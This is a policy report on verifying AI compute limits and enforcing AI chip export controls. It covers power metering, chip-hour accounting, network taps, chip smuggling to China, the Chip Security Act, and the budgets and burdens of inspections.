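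For an A100, the worst-case limit on hidden work is 1.16 times the chip's normal capacity. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a number format that runs twice as fast. This is a cautious upper limit, and real operators may not be able to reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues ran a test in which a run with hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity used the same total energy as an honest run. The true maximum is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 times the chip's capacity.

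The limit falls if the verifier knows more, as the following table shows. Each row includes the knowledge in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy per declared operation, from re-running the work at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads tested | 0.071 |
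| The chip was in use throughout, so its background power was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The verifier can't yet achieve the last figure. Re-running the work helps only if the verifier knows the original chip's clock speed, and no current method can reliably measure that without trusting the chip. If the clock speed is unknown, the limit stays at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might eventually provide a reliable measurement.

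The measurements also come from individual chips, and Kimpson and colleagues have no equivalent formula for a whole facility. If the 41% carried over to a site with 10,000 chips, the operator could hide work equal to 4,100 chips running full time. A meter that can detect the rhythm of a large training run may therefore be of little use for checking a limit on total computation.

### Accounting for chip-hours

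Chip-hour accounting is based on the idea that a chip fully occupied by declared work has no time for hidden work, whatever the power meter shows. The verifier multiplies the number of chips in the register by the hours in the period, and the operator has to explain how it used those chip-hours.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares 6.5 million chip-hours of inference and 400,000 of repairs and idle time. That leaves 300,000 chip-hours unexplained, equivalent to about 417 chips running all month. The verifier can then decide whether the gap is large enough to matter under the treaty.

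The method works on existing chips, and the operator reveals only when each job ran, how many chips it used and what kind of work it was. This information may be commercially sensitive, but it doesn't include the models or data. The main weakness is that an operator can exaggerate how long its declared jobs took. Chips rarely reach their maximum speed on real work, so the verifier has to estimate how quickly an honest operator would have finished each job. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the unsolved problems.

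They expect monitoring from outside the chip to work best when a treaty can tolerate a fairly large error. The tolerable error is likely to shrink, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computation.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The verifier can test the operator's account by repeating some of the work on machines it trusts. For training, the operator saves regular snapshots of the model, along with the training code and data. The verifier picks two consecutive snapshots at random, repeats the training between them, and checks whether the result matches. For inference, it reruns a sample of past prompts and checks the answers. The number of reruns needed is calculated the same way as the number of chips to check on a visit.

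A match shows that the declared work could have produced the result, but a dishonest operator might have made a false record that also passes. Baker and colleagues describe extra checks against this, such as requiring the operator to process its training data in a verifiably random order. Researchers have done only limited testing of these checks. Honest results may also differ slightly, because some chips add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues think operators could control the random part of this variation with little overhead.

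Re-running works with existing chips, but it exposes much more than a power meter does, because the trusted machines need the operator's model, code and data. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a small cluster that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and run the machines, while the operator would control what information left the room.

A sample of declared work also cannot reveal jobs the operator did not declare. The verifier needs chip-hour accounts or network records to find those.

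### Network taps and MIRI's design

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. It could show a verifier directly what data enters and leaves a group of chips. Stock exchanges and security teams already use taps to record network traffic.

A tap would be most informative on the connections between individual chips. Baker and colleagues consider tapping them very difficult, because they are proprietary, carry terabytes of data a second, and are sometimes part of the same package as the chip. Taps between servers would be easier to add to existing equipment but would capture less. Even there, a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so the tap would have to record a sample or process the data immediately. The operator may also encrypt the traffic, and then the tap is useful only if the operator gives the analysis system the key.

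An operator would be very reluctant to let a rival copy its network traffic. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya proposes a way around this. MIRI also employs one of the researchers behind the NVML study. The paper's design assumes that each side may be a hostile state and that neither will trust the other's chips.

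In this design, the operator divides its chips into pods of perhaps a few hundred. Each pod can communicate with the outside only through a cable with a tap. The tap sends the verifier hashes, which are short codes calculated from the traffic, instead of the traffic itself. Nobody can practically reconstruct the data from a hash, but any later change to the data would produce a different hash. The operator keeps the original data and can calculate the hashes itself to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.

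Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must load the corresponding data onto an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre. These include at least one computer that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each computer checks that the data matches the hashes, re-runs the work and determines whether it followed the rules. The verdict leaves the data centre only if all the computers agree, and it contains as little information as possible.

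This would let a treaty body check much more than whether a site was training. For example, it could check that the operator ran only approved models. Cankaya argues that total computation figures would not be enough to check such rules. The verifier would learn which hashes it had tested and whether they passed, but would not see the prompts, answers or model weights.

The design is meant to work with existing AI chips and ordinary network parts, and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors. But it is still a draft, and nobody has built the whole system. Researchers do not yet know exactly what traffic enters and leaves a typical pod, or whether simple optical splitters will work reliably at the speeds of the fastest AI networks. The design also needs constant physical security, because an extra cable that bypassed the tap would defeat it.

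A failed check would still need an explanation, because a hash might not match if the operator cheated or if a memory chip was faulty. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, and that they first test the system to learn how often checks fail when nobody has cheated.

The same equipment could also check what is in a pod's memory. The verifier would fill all of it with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces. If the pod returned them correctly and quickly enough, that would show the random data still filled the memory, leaving no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the main memory and hours for the storage drives, so the check could be run only occasionally.

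### Limiting the bandwidth between pods

Dividing a site into pods can also help prevent large training runs. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a pod that only runs inference mostly receives prompts and sends back answers. If the cables between pods are too slow for training, the pods can't easily train a large model together.

In a hypothetical example, pods training a model with one trillion parameters have to exchange two bytes per parameter, or two terabytes, in every training cycle. Over a connection of one gigabyte a second, the exchange would take about 33 minutes, whereas a normal training cycle takes about a second. A pod producing one million tokens (pieces of text) a second would need only about four megabytes a second to send them out. Loading a new model of the same size would also take about 33 minutes, which an operator could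 probably accept if it happened only occasionally.

Inspectors could enforce the limit by controlling the cables and network equipment between pods, without relying on the chips' keys or seeing the operator's data. This approach would work with existing chips, but many sites would need rewiring, and they would have to change the network back before starting any permitted large-scale training.

The limit would not stop a pod of several hundred chips from training a smaller model by itself, and it would become less effective as researchers develop training methods that need less communication. The verifier would have to set the pod size and connection speed based on the smallest training run the treaty needs to prevent, and lower them if that threshold fell.

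## Export controls without chip-level checks

An export regulator rarely has the access needed to install off-chip sensors and network taps, because the chips are in other countries and belong to private companies. Its strongest powers are over chips that the supplier has not yet delivered, because an honest supplier will not ship a chip if the regulator refuses a licence.

Chips already abroad are much harder to control. US law still applies to many of them, so an owner in Malaysia may need American permission to send one to China. But BIS cannot switch off the chip, and it needs consent to enter the owner's building. It can only investigate violations, penalise the people and companies responsible, and block further supplies to them. Suppose a Malaysian company has 20,000 chips and has ordered 10,000 more, and BIS learns that it has lost track of 5,000 of the chips it already had. BIS can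 stop the new order, but the missing 5,000 will keep working wherever they are.

A break in hardware governance mostly affects control of chips already exported, since licences and customs declarations for new exports do not depend on the chips' keys. However, the regulator may have approved sales to riskier buyers because it expected to track the chips afterwards. Those buyers could then hold more chips than if the regulator had never relied on tracking.

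The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 without requiring the chips to report their location. The results so far are the best available evidence of how well export controls work without chip-level checks.

### How BIS finds diversion

BIS's first records are licence applications, which name the buyer, the intended user and the purpose. BIS can attach conditions when it approves a licence. Trade data show which goods crossed which borders. If a small trading company with no data centre imports $50 million of AI servers and soon afterwards exports "computer parts" to Hong Kong, an analyst has reason to investigate.

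BIS also uses intelligence reports, tips from industry and companies' voluntary disclosures of their own violations, according to Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise. None of these requires a working on-chip mechanism. A competitor may notice a reseller offering chips it should not have, for example, and a company that discloses a violation can usually expect a smaller penalty.

In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as declared. BIS can do this before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is a real business, or after delivery, to see whether the item is there. The host government normally has to agree, and in China its officials arrange the visit. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on a list that makes exports to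 it more difficult. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List, whose members generally need a licence to receive American technology.

BIS completed more than 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, covering all kinds of controlled goods, including aircraft parts and machine tools. It had roughly a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. If they had done all the checks, each would have averaged about one every two working days, although embassy staff and agents visiting from the United States also do some. A check at that pace can establish that a company exists and has servers, but it leaves little time to open 300 of them. Inspectors would need to open that many for a 95% chance of noticing that 1% of a large site's servers are missing.

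Feldgoise told Tavenner that two features of the chip trade make this work harder. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the chips are made outside the United States, where American police and customs officers cannot easily intercept them. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is another chance to divert it.

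### Checks by the exporter

Exporters can do some of the checking themselves. Avellar recommends that they use specialised platforms to search corporate filings for hidden links between a buyer and a company on the Entity List. They could also compare the buyer's stated purpose with its actual business. For example, a property company that orders 4,000 AI chips for research should at least have to explain the order. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar considers methods that rely on private companies the most practical for now.

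These checks happen before the sale, and Avellar notes that they cannot monitor a buyer afterwards. A company can pass honestly and then change owners, resell its chips or run out of money. The exporter can repeat the checks when the buyer places another order, but a smuggler may avoid repeat checks by using a new company for each purchase.

The Information reported that Nvidia now won't assign chips to a neocloud until the neocloud names its customers and says how much capacity each one needs (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Nvidia can take the chips back if the intended building is late. This would help with a common cover story, in which the buyer says that the chips are in storage until a building is ready.

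Export conditions are harder to enforce once the chips are in China. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, explain that sellers must identify downstream users, restrict resale and disclose anyone who will use the chips remotely. They doubt that BIS can verify much of this inside China, where owners can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

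The same policy requires H200s bound for China to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, so the government can collect a 25% tariff. The laboratory could also record each chip's serial number and hardware fingerprint. If someone later broke a chip's security, inspectors with access to the chip would then have a trusted reference to compare it against.

### How many chips reached China

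By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, or nearly 19,000 a month. Tavenner equates this to the computing power of one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips directly. Criminal indictments and journalists' investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the number of chips in those schemes is a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have used this evidence to estimate the total with statistical models. Their estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling they assume goes undetected. For example, if the known schemes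 moved 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 with half of all smuggling undetected, but 500,000 with 90% undetected. CNAS's estimate for 2024 alone ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000.

Figures from different studies may also count different things. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, cites an estimate of more than one million Nvidia chips reaching China through grey markets since October 2022. But those chips were versions that Nvidia had made less powerful, and it could legally sell some of these versions to China for part of that time, so adding them to the 450,000 would make little sense.

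Publicly available documents reveal only a tiny part of the trade. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces three routes using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings. The study comes from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks.

The first route was direct purchase. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, mostly as part of larger contracts through companies without the usual credentials. The second route ran through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Kondi found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went from these countries to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

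The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain around 450 chips. The two routes together would then account for about 500, or roughly one for every 900 in the estimate of 450,000. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since they include only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

The third route is harder to assess because it involves concealed ownership. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and Kondi found a complicated ownership structure with possible ties to China. Unclear ownership does not prove that any chips left their approved sites. But $4.6 billion could buy as many as 150,000 chips at $30,000 each, so BIS would learn far more from locating this one importer's chips than from finding another 50 small shipments.

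### One prosecution

In October 2025 the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and the real recipients, and received more than $50 million that came from China. In a linked case, prosecutors alleged that workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand before shipping the chips as ordinary computer parts.

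Investigators could build the case from payments, shipping papers and physical goods, all of which would still exist if the chips' hardware governance were broken. But the scheme had been running for months and, at $30,000 per chip, involved about 5,300 chips, just over 1% of the estimated 450,000. A working location check might have revealed sooner that some of the chips were in the wrong country, but only if the buyers had connected them to the network and left the check on.

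### Is stopping large networks enough?

Feldgoise defends this record by arguing that export enforcement aims to find and disrupt large smuggling rings and reduce future diversion, because stopping every chip would be impossible. If a ring moves 2,000 chips a month and BIS breaks it up after ten months, 20,000 chips have already been smuggled, but the ring might otherwise have moved another 24,000 over the following year. Breaking it up also makes smuggling riskier for others, who may demand more money or quit.

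This is a reasonable aim for export controls, which can slow a rival's AI development even if they leak. But it is hard to tell whether BIS is achieving it, because the aim does not specify how large a smuggling ring BIS should be able to detect, or how quickly, and nobody knows what share of the rings it has found. The existing system is also struggling, according to Tavenner's interview. The aim would be useless for a treaty that forbids unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, because a smuggler could exceed that limit with three ordinary servers.

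Licensing decisions can matter more than smuggling. Records released by a House committee in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but that it was unclear how many had arrived. The approved total is nearly twice the estimated number of chips smuggled in 2024–25. A government that loses confidence in its chips' hardware governance can reduce licensed exports by approving fewer chips.

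### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some method of detecting diversion after a chip leaves the United States. In the March 2026 committee version, the Commerce Department would have to impose this requirement within a year of the Act becoming law. An earlier version allowed 180 days.

The Act would accept company attestations, on-site inspections and ping-based location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If someone defeated the location signals, the Commerce Department could therefore switch to on-site inspections without a new law. Attestations would be a much weaker replacement, since a company that had sold its chips to a smuggler could sign a false statement. That statement might help prosecutors later, but it would not help find the chips.

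Congress has also considered what should happen when a check fails. The March text, as quoted by Rehman, would require exporters to tell BIS whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in an approved place, including when there was evidence of tampering or false signals. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June provides only that the final rule "may include" such a requirement. If the Commerce Department left it out, a company that discovered its customers had broken the checks would have no duty under this rule to tell BIS. The March text would also allow but not require the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without that record, BIS would have to start building one after the checks had been broken.

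CSIS criticised an earlier draft for not specifying how to verify a chip's location if an attacker compromised its trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor that isolates keys and sensitive code from the rest of the system. It also criticised the draft for not specifying what would happen to users who faked their signals. The option of on-site audits partly addresses the first criticism. The reporting rule would partly address the second if the Commerce Department adopted it, though a report would only start an investigation.

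The main disagreement is about where to focus effort. CSIS argues that BIS needs more investigators, better supply-chain analysis, and officials working alongside governments in places such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. These would still be useful after the chips' hardware governance is broken, which is a strong argument for funding them even if the chips also have location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them.

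The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. One of the two related bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the second would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

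### When the chip stays and the user is elsewhere

Finding a chip in its approved data centre does not show who is renting it. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

Tang and Tran describe renting advanced chips from a cloud company as a path of least resistance for companies that cannot import them. Renting is in some ways easier to control than smuggling, because the cloud company already measures each customer's use for billing and can cut off access immediately. A broken on-chip mechanism would not affect those billing records. However, a restricted customer can conceal its identity by renting through an intermediary, and the cloud company may prefer not to look closely at a paying customer.

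Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

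The threshold is 12 million points of processing performance, according to Faisal. On the scale that US export rules use for individual chips, an H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is far fewer than a leading developer uses to train a model. But a customer might rent 700 H100s at each of ten data centres, 7,000 in total, without exceeding the threshold at any site. Training one large model this way would be awkward, though many smaller jobs could run separately.

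Tang and Tran discuss this splitting problem. If a company can divide a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the regulator may need to set its threshold ten times lower than the size of job it wants to control. Cloud companies would also have to compare customers' payments, identities and patterns of use to find linked accounts. A lower threshold would therefore reduce privacy, mostly for ordinary researchers and businesses.

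The rule also restricts the flow of chips to countries that smugglers and remote customers have used. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS will therefore see more sales before they happen, and it can demand the names of remote users as a condition of approval. It will have to check the cloud company's records to find out whether those names are complete.

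### What a regulator could do after a break

Suppose BIS has licensed 200,000 chips on the condition that they answer location checks. Buyers have received 120,000 of them, spread evenly across 40 data centres, and are waiting for the other 80,000. BIS then learns that someone can forge the replies.

BIS could suspend every licence that depended on the checks. This would be quick and would keep the 80,000 undelivered chips from buyers who may not be trustworthy, but it would not affect the 120,000 already abroad. It would also harm honest buyers, who may have built data centres for chips that no longer arrive. The scope of the suspension should therefore depend on how many chips the break affects. If an attacker has extracted keys from a few chips in one building, BIS could suspend deliveries to that owner. If the manufacturer's signing key has leaked, BIS would have reason to suspend licences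 for the whole model.

Requiring audits is BIS's only option for learning much about the 120,000 delivered chips. Each site has 3,000, so inspectors would need to check about 285 per site for a 95% chance of detecting a loss if 1% were missing. That is roughly 11,400 checks across the 40 sites. If a team can finish one site a week, five teams would need eight weeks.

BIS should first visit buyers that have unclear owners or suspicious trade records, because an owner who hears about the break could use the weeks before a visit to bring chips back. If possible, it should send the first teams before it announces the break. BIS would also need the right to make these visits. A licence that already requires the buyer to accept audits at short notice would be much more useful than one that BIS has to renegotiate after the checks have failed.

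BIS could also have suppliers withhold new chips and support from owners who refuse an audit or cannot account for their chips. Withholding support alone would work slowly, because an AI chip can run for years without help from Nvidia, unlike chipmaking machines, which need regular servicing by the companies that built them. An owner that lost 3% of its chips to failure each year and could not replace them would still have 91% of them after three years. Software updates are also difficult to withhold, since another customer can pass on a copy.

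Withholding new chips gives BIS more leverage, because a cloud company that cannot buy the next generation may lose its customers. BIS could hold back the 80,000 undelivered chips and release each buyer's share once its site has passed an audit, which would give honest owners a reason to admit inspectors quickly. A permanent ban would remove that reason, so it makes more sense as a penalty for proven diversion than as a first response. Withholding chips would put less pressure on a buyer that could buy Chinese chips instead.

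None of this would put much pressure on a front company set up for a single purchase, since it has no future orders to lose. The distributor that sold it the chips and the server maker that supplied the distributor usually have future orders at stake, so BIS could withhold new deliveries from them until they show where their earlier sales went.

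## What the fallback costs

Replacing forged reports with inspections costs public money and burdens operators. They lose computing time while inspectors open their servers, and each visit may expose commercial or military secrets. Some honest operators will also face accusations over a wrong label or a lost repair record. Reducing one of these burdens often increases another.

### What CSET's simulation compared

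The best evidence on public cost comes from the CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, in their report *Tracking AI Chips* and a companion article. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Feldgoise told Tavenner that for each one they modelled the cost of ping-based checks and physical inspections, and the number of diverted chips each method would probably detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario.

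Ping-based checks are cheap because one system can serve every chip. IAPS estimated that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Checking another 10,000 chips adds almost nothing to that. Inspection costs, by contrast, rise with each additional site, since every site needs its own inspection.

This ranking depends on the replies being genuine. If owners can forge them, ping-based checks may detect nothing, and an inspection that finds even one missing chip does better per dollar. The simulation then no longer helps BIS choose between the methods, but it still indicates that inspections are expensive. An agency that had followed CSET's advice to use inspections only as a supplement would also suddenly need many more inspectors than it had.

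BIS would still have good reason to keep the ping-based system running, since it costs little and some smugglers may not know how to forge replies. A suspicious reply would still be a useful lead, but a normal one would no longer show that the chip was in the right place.

Counting detected chips per dollar also leaves out deterrence. A system that discouraged all smuggling would detect nothing and appear worthless. Feldgoise expects location checks to deter some smugglers by raising their costs, but thinks nobody can know exactly how many.

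### What the agencies can afford

BIS has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, almost twice the $235 million it received for 2026, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The money would pay for 1,077 positions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers to help with licensing decisions and testify in criminal cases.

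Congress may approve less than the $450 million requested for 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million for 2026, and Congress provided about 78% of that. The same share of the 2027 request would be about $350 million. Avellar thinks even the full $450 million would not completely close the gap between BIS's resources and its work, which covers many goods besides chips.

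BIS would also have to hire much faster than it has before. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that funded positions at BIS rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, an increase of 182 in 11 years. Reaching 1,077 by 2027 would mean adding 492 in three years. GAO also found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and sets its staffing needs one year at a time. BIS is therefore unlikely to keep inspectors in reserve for a break that may never happen.

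Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through larger fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), BIS head Kessler called earlier penalties for export violations "anemic". Fines could cover some of the cost, but they are an unreliable way to fund inspections. Inspectors who find every chip in place bring in no money, and a smuggler's front company may have no assets left to seize. A treaty body probably could not fine a state.

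The IAEA is the obvious model for a treaty body. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. In 2021 it had 280 inspectors, or about one for every two or three facilities.

That ratio is a poor guide to the cost of inspecting data centres. The IAEA does most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which would probably be the main parties to a chip treaty, let it inspect only facilities they have offered. Nuclear material can stay under the same seal for years, while technicians regularly open servers for repairs. Inspectors can also identify uranium and plutonium by their radiation, but a chip with broken controls emits no similar signal to prove which chip it is.

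Treaties between the United States and Russia are a closer political parallel. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that each side declared the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons, and the other checked the declaration with satellites and visits that mostly involved simple measurement. Counting servers is similar work, but there would be more of it. Scher and colleagues note that START I involved hundreds of inspections in its first few years, whereas visiting 100 data centres every quarter would take 400 inspections a year.

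### A budget for 100 sites

Suppose a verifier inspects 100 declared sites every quarter, and each site has 10,000 chips. At each visit, inspectors check 300 chips chosen at random, which gives them a 95% chance of noticing if 1% are missing.

The budget bases staff costs on figures that BIS gave Congress. Roll Call reports a request of nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support specialists, or about $485,000 per position. The previous year's request for 226 enforcement positions came to about $469,000 each. These amounts cover much more than salaries. The estimate could be too high, because the amounts may include one-off hiring costs and criminal investigators may cost more than people who count servers.

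The other figures are assumptions. A team of four takes a week per site, including travel and writing the report, and works 40 weeks a year, so the verifier needs ten teams, or 40 inspectors. It also employs 20 people to plan visits and analyse the results.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 positions at $485,000 | $29.1 million |
| Travel | 1,600 inspector trips at $3,000 | $4.8 million |
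| Seals and equipment | 400 visits at $5,000 | $2.0 million |
| Total | | $35.9 million |

The fallback would cost about $36 million a year, which is about $90,000 per visit, or $36 for each of the million chips. That is about 0.1% of the purchase price of a $30,000 chip each year. The total equals 8% of the budget BIS requested for 2027, or 15% of what it received for 2026. If each visit took two weeks instead of one, the staff cost would double and the total would rise to about $65 million.

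The cost per diverted chip detected depends on how many chips are missing. If one site loses 100 chips and inspectors discover the loss, the verifier has spent about $359,000 per missing chip, roughly 12 times the price of a new one. If ten sites each lose 1,000, the figure falls to about $3,600. Nobody knows how much smuggling there is, so it is unclear whether the inspections would look wasteful or cheap by this measure.

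The budget covers only chip counts at declared sites. Cameras, satellite images and searches for undeclared sites would cost extra.

### What operators lose

A chip count interrupts little computing if the operator can switch off one server at a time. Most of the 300 chips would be in different eight-chip servers, so inspectors would need to open about 270 servers. If each server is off for two hours, the site loses about 4,300 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $13,000 per visit, or about $5 million a year for 400 visits.

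Interrupting a large training run could cost far more. Its chips work in step, so removing one server can stop all of them unless the operator has a spare ready. If a site had to stop completely for a 40-hour inspection, it would lose 400,000 chip-hours, worth $1.2 million at $3 per chip-hour. Across 400 visits, the loss would be $480 million, more than 13 times the verifier's budget. Inspecting during planned maintenance would avoid much of this loss, but the owner would then know when to expect the inspectors.

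The harm from exposed secrets is harder to put in dollars, and it depends on the method. Reading serial numbers reveals how many chips a company has and how it arranges them, while re-running its training can require access to its models and data. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their draft treaty. The treaty would let inspectors review training data and code on site, under supervision, but would forbid them to remove data or storage devices. Cankaya's design would expose less, but the verifier would have to pay for guards and wiring inspections.

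A state may also worry about revealing a data centre's floor plan and power connections, which would help an enemy attack or sabotage it. Rules about customers' data would not remove that worry, so a government might accept inspectors at commercial sites and refuse them at military ones.

Honest operators also bear much of the cost of false accusations. If 2% of visits to honest sites end with a discrepancy the operator cannot explain within a few days, the 400 visits a year would lead to about eight unfounded investigations. If each occupied two inspectors for three months, the eight investigations would cost the verifier about $2 million in staff time.

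The operator could lose much more. If BIS held back 2,000 new chips during an investigation, $60 million of hardware would sit idle. Between rival states, a false accusation could also damage the treaty, since the accused government might restrict later visits. Spending more on each investigation may therefore save money overall.

### Gathering chips into fewer places

A verifier needs fewer visits if the same chips are in fewer buildings. The following table shows this for one million chips spread over different numbers of sites. The earlier assumptions still apply, including one week per visit and a 95% chance of noticing a 1% loss at any site.

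| Sites | Chips per site | Checks per visit | Positions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 300 | 6 | $3.6 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 300 | 60 | $36 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 260 | 600 | $359 million |

With 1,000 sites, the verifier would need more people than BIS had positions for in 2024. It could instead visit 100 randomly chosen sites each quarter for the original $36 million, but each site would go an average of two and a half years between visits.

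Some of the saving at large sites comes from accepting larger losses, because 1% is 1,000 chips at a site with 100,000 but ten at a site with 1,000. If the verifier wants to notice 100 missing chips at a site of any size, it needs about 29,000 checks a quarter in all three cases. Ten sites would then need as many inspectors as 100 sites, because checking each of the ten would take a team about ten weeks a quarter. However, each team could stay at one site almost all year, as American inspectors did at the Votkinsk missile plant, which would make it much harder for the owner to bring missing chips back just for an inspection.

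With 1,000 sites, each visit would need only 29 checks, but the inspectors would still have to travel, get through security and examine the building. Even if a team could finish two sites a week, staff alone would cost about $146 million a year.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give states 120 days to gather every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. If the treaty's technical body found too many facilities to monitor, it could require states to consolidate further. To keep travel manageable, the draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into larger ones.

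Consolidating chips into fewer sites would not save enough on inspections to pay for many new buildings. At the rate in Epoch AI's cost model, new sites for one million H100-equivalents would cost about $12 billion before any computing equipment. Moving from 1,000 sites to 100 saves at most about $323 million a year, so recovering that sum would take at least 37 years. Consolidation makes more financial sense where an existing data centre has spare room, or where the owner has not yet installed the chips. Otherwise, better assurance would have to justify the expense.

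Owners may also expect compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, and would have to pay for what it took. They see consolidating chips as an advantage because other states could disable them more easily if a government broke the treaty. The government that owned the chips would probably see this as a reason to keep them spread out. An export regulator has less power to make foreign companies move their chips, but it could favour large, accessible sites when it grants licences.

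### Cheaper ways to inspect

The accredited private auditors that Avellar proposes could take over much of the government's work. If exporters paid for all 400 visits, the cost would be only about $36 per chip per year. BIS could repeat 20 of the audits for about $1.8 million.

The main objection is that an auditor who depends on the inspected company for business has a reason to be lenient. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, from a British security think tank, reports that smugglers have used non-functional replicas of servers to pass compliance inspections. An auditor could catch this by testing the performance of randomly chosen servers, but a company could hire a cheaper auditor who only reads labels. BIS should therefore assign the auditors itself and pay them from a common fund. Rival states probably wouldn't accept a private firm from the country under inspection, so this saving is mostly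 limited to export regulators.

Visiting only when something looks wrong would save more. If tips, trade records or changes in power use led inspectors to visit ten of the 100 sites each quarter, one team could do the work for about $3.6 million a year. But inspectors would never visit an owner who avoided suspicion.

Adding random visits would reduce this weakness. If the verifier also visited 20 sites at random each quarter, it would make 120 visits a year in total, for about $10.8 million. Each site would then have a 59% chance of at least one random visit within a year. This seems a better use of a small budget than relying entirely on anomalies, though an owner might still take the risk if it could train a forbidden model in a few months.

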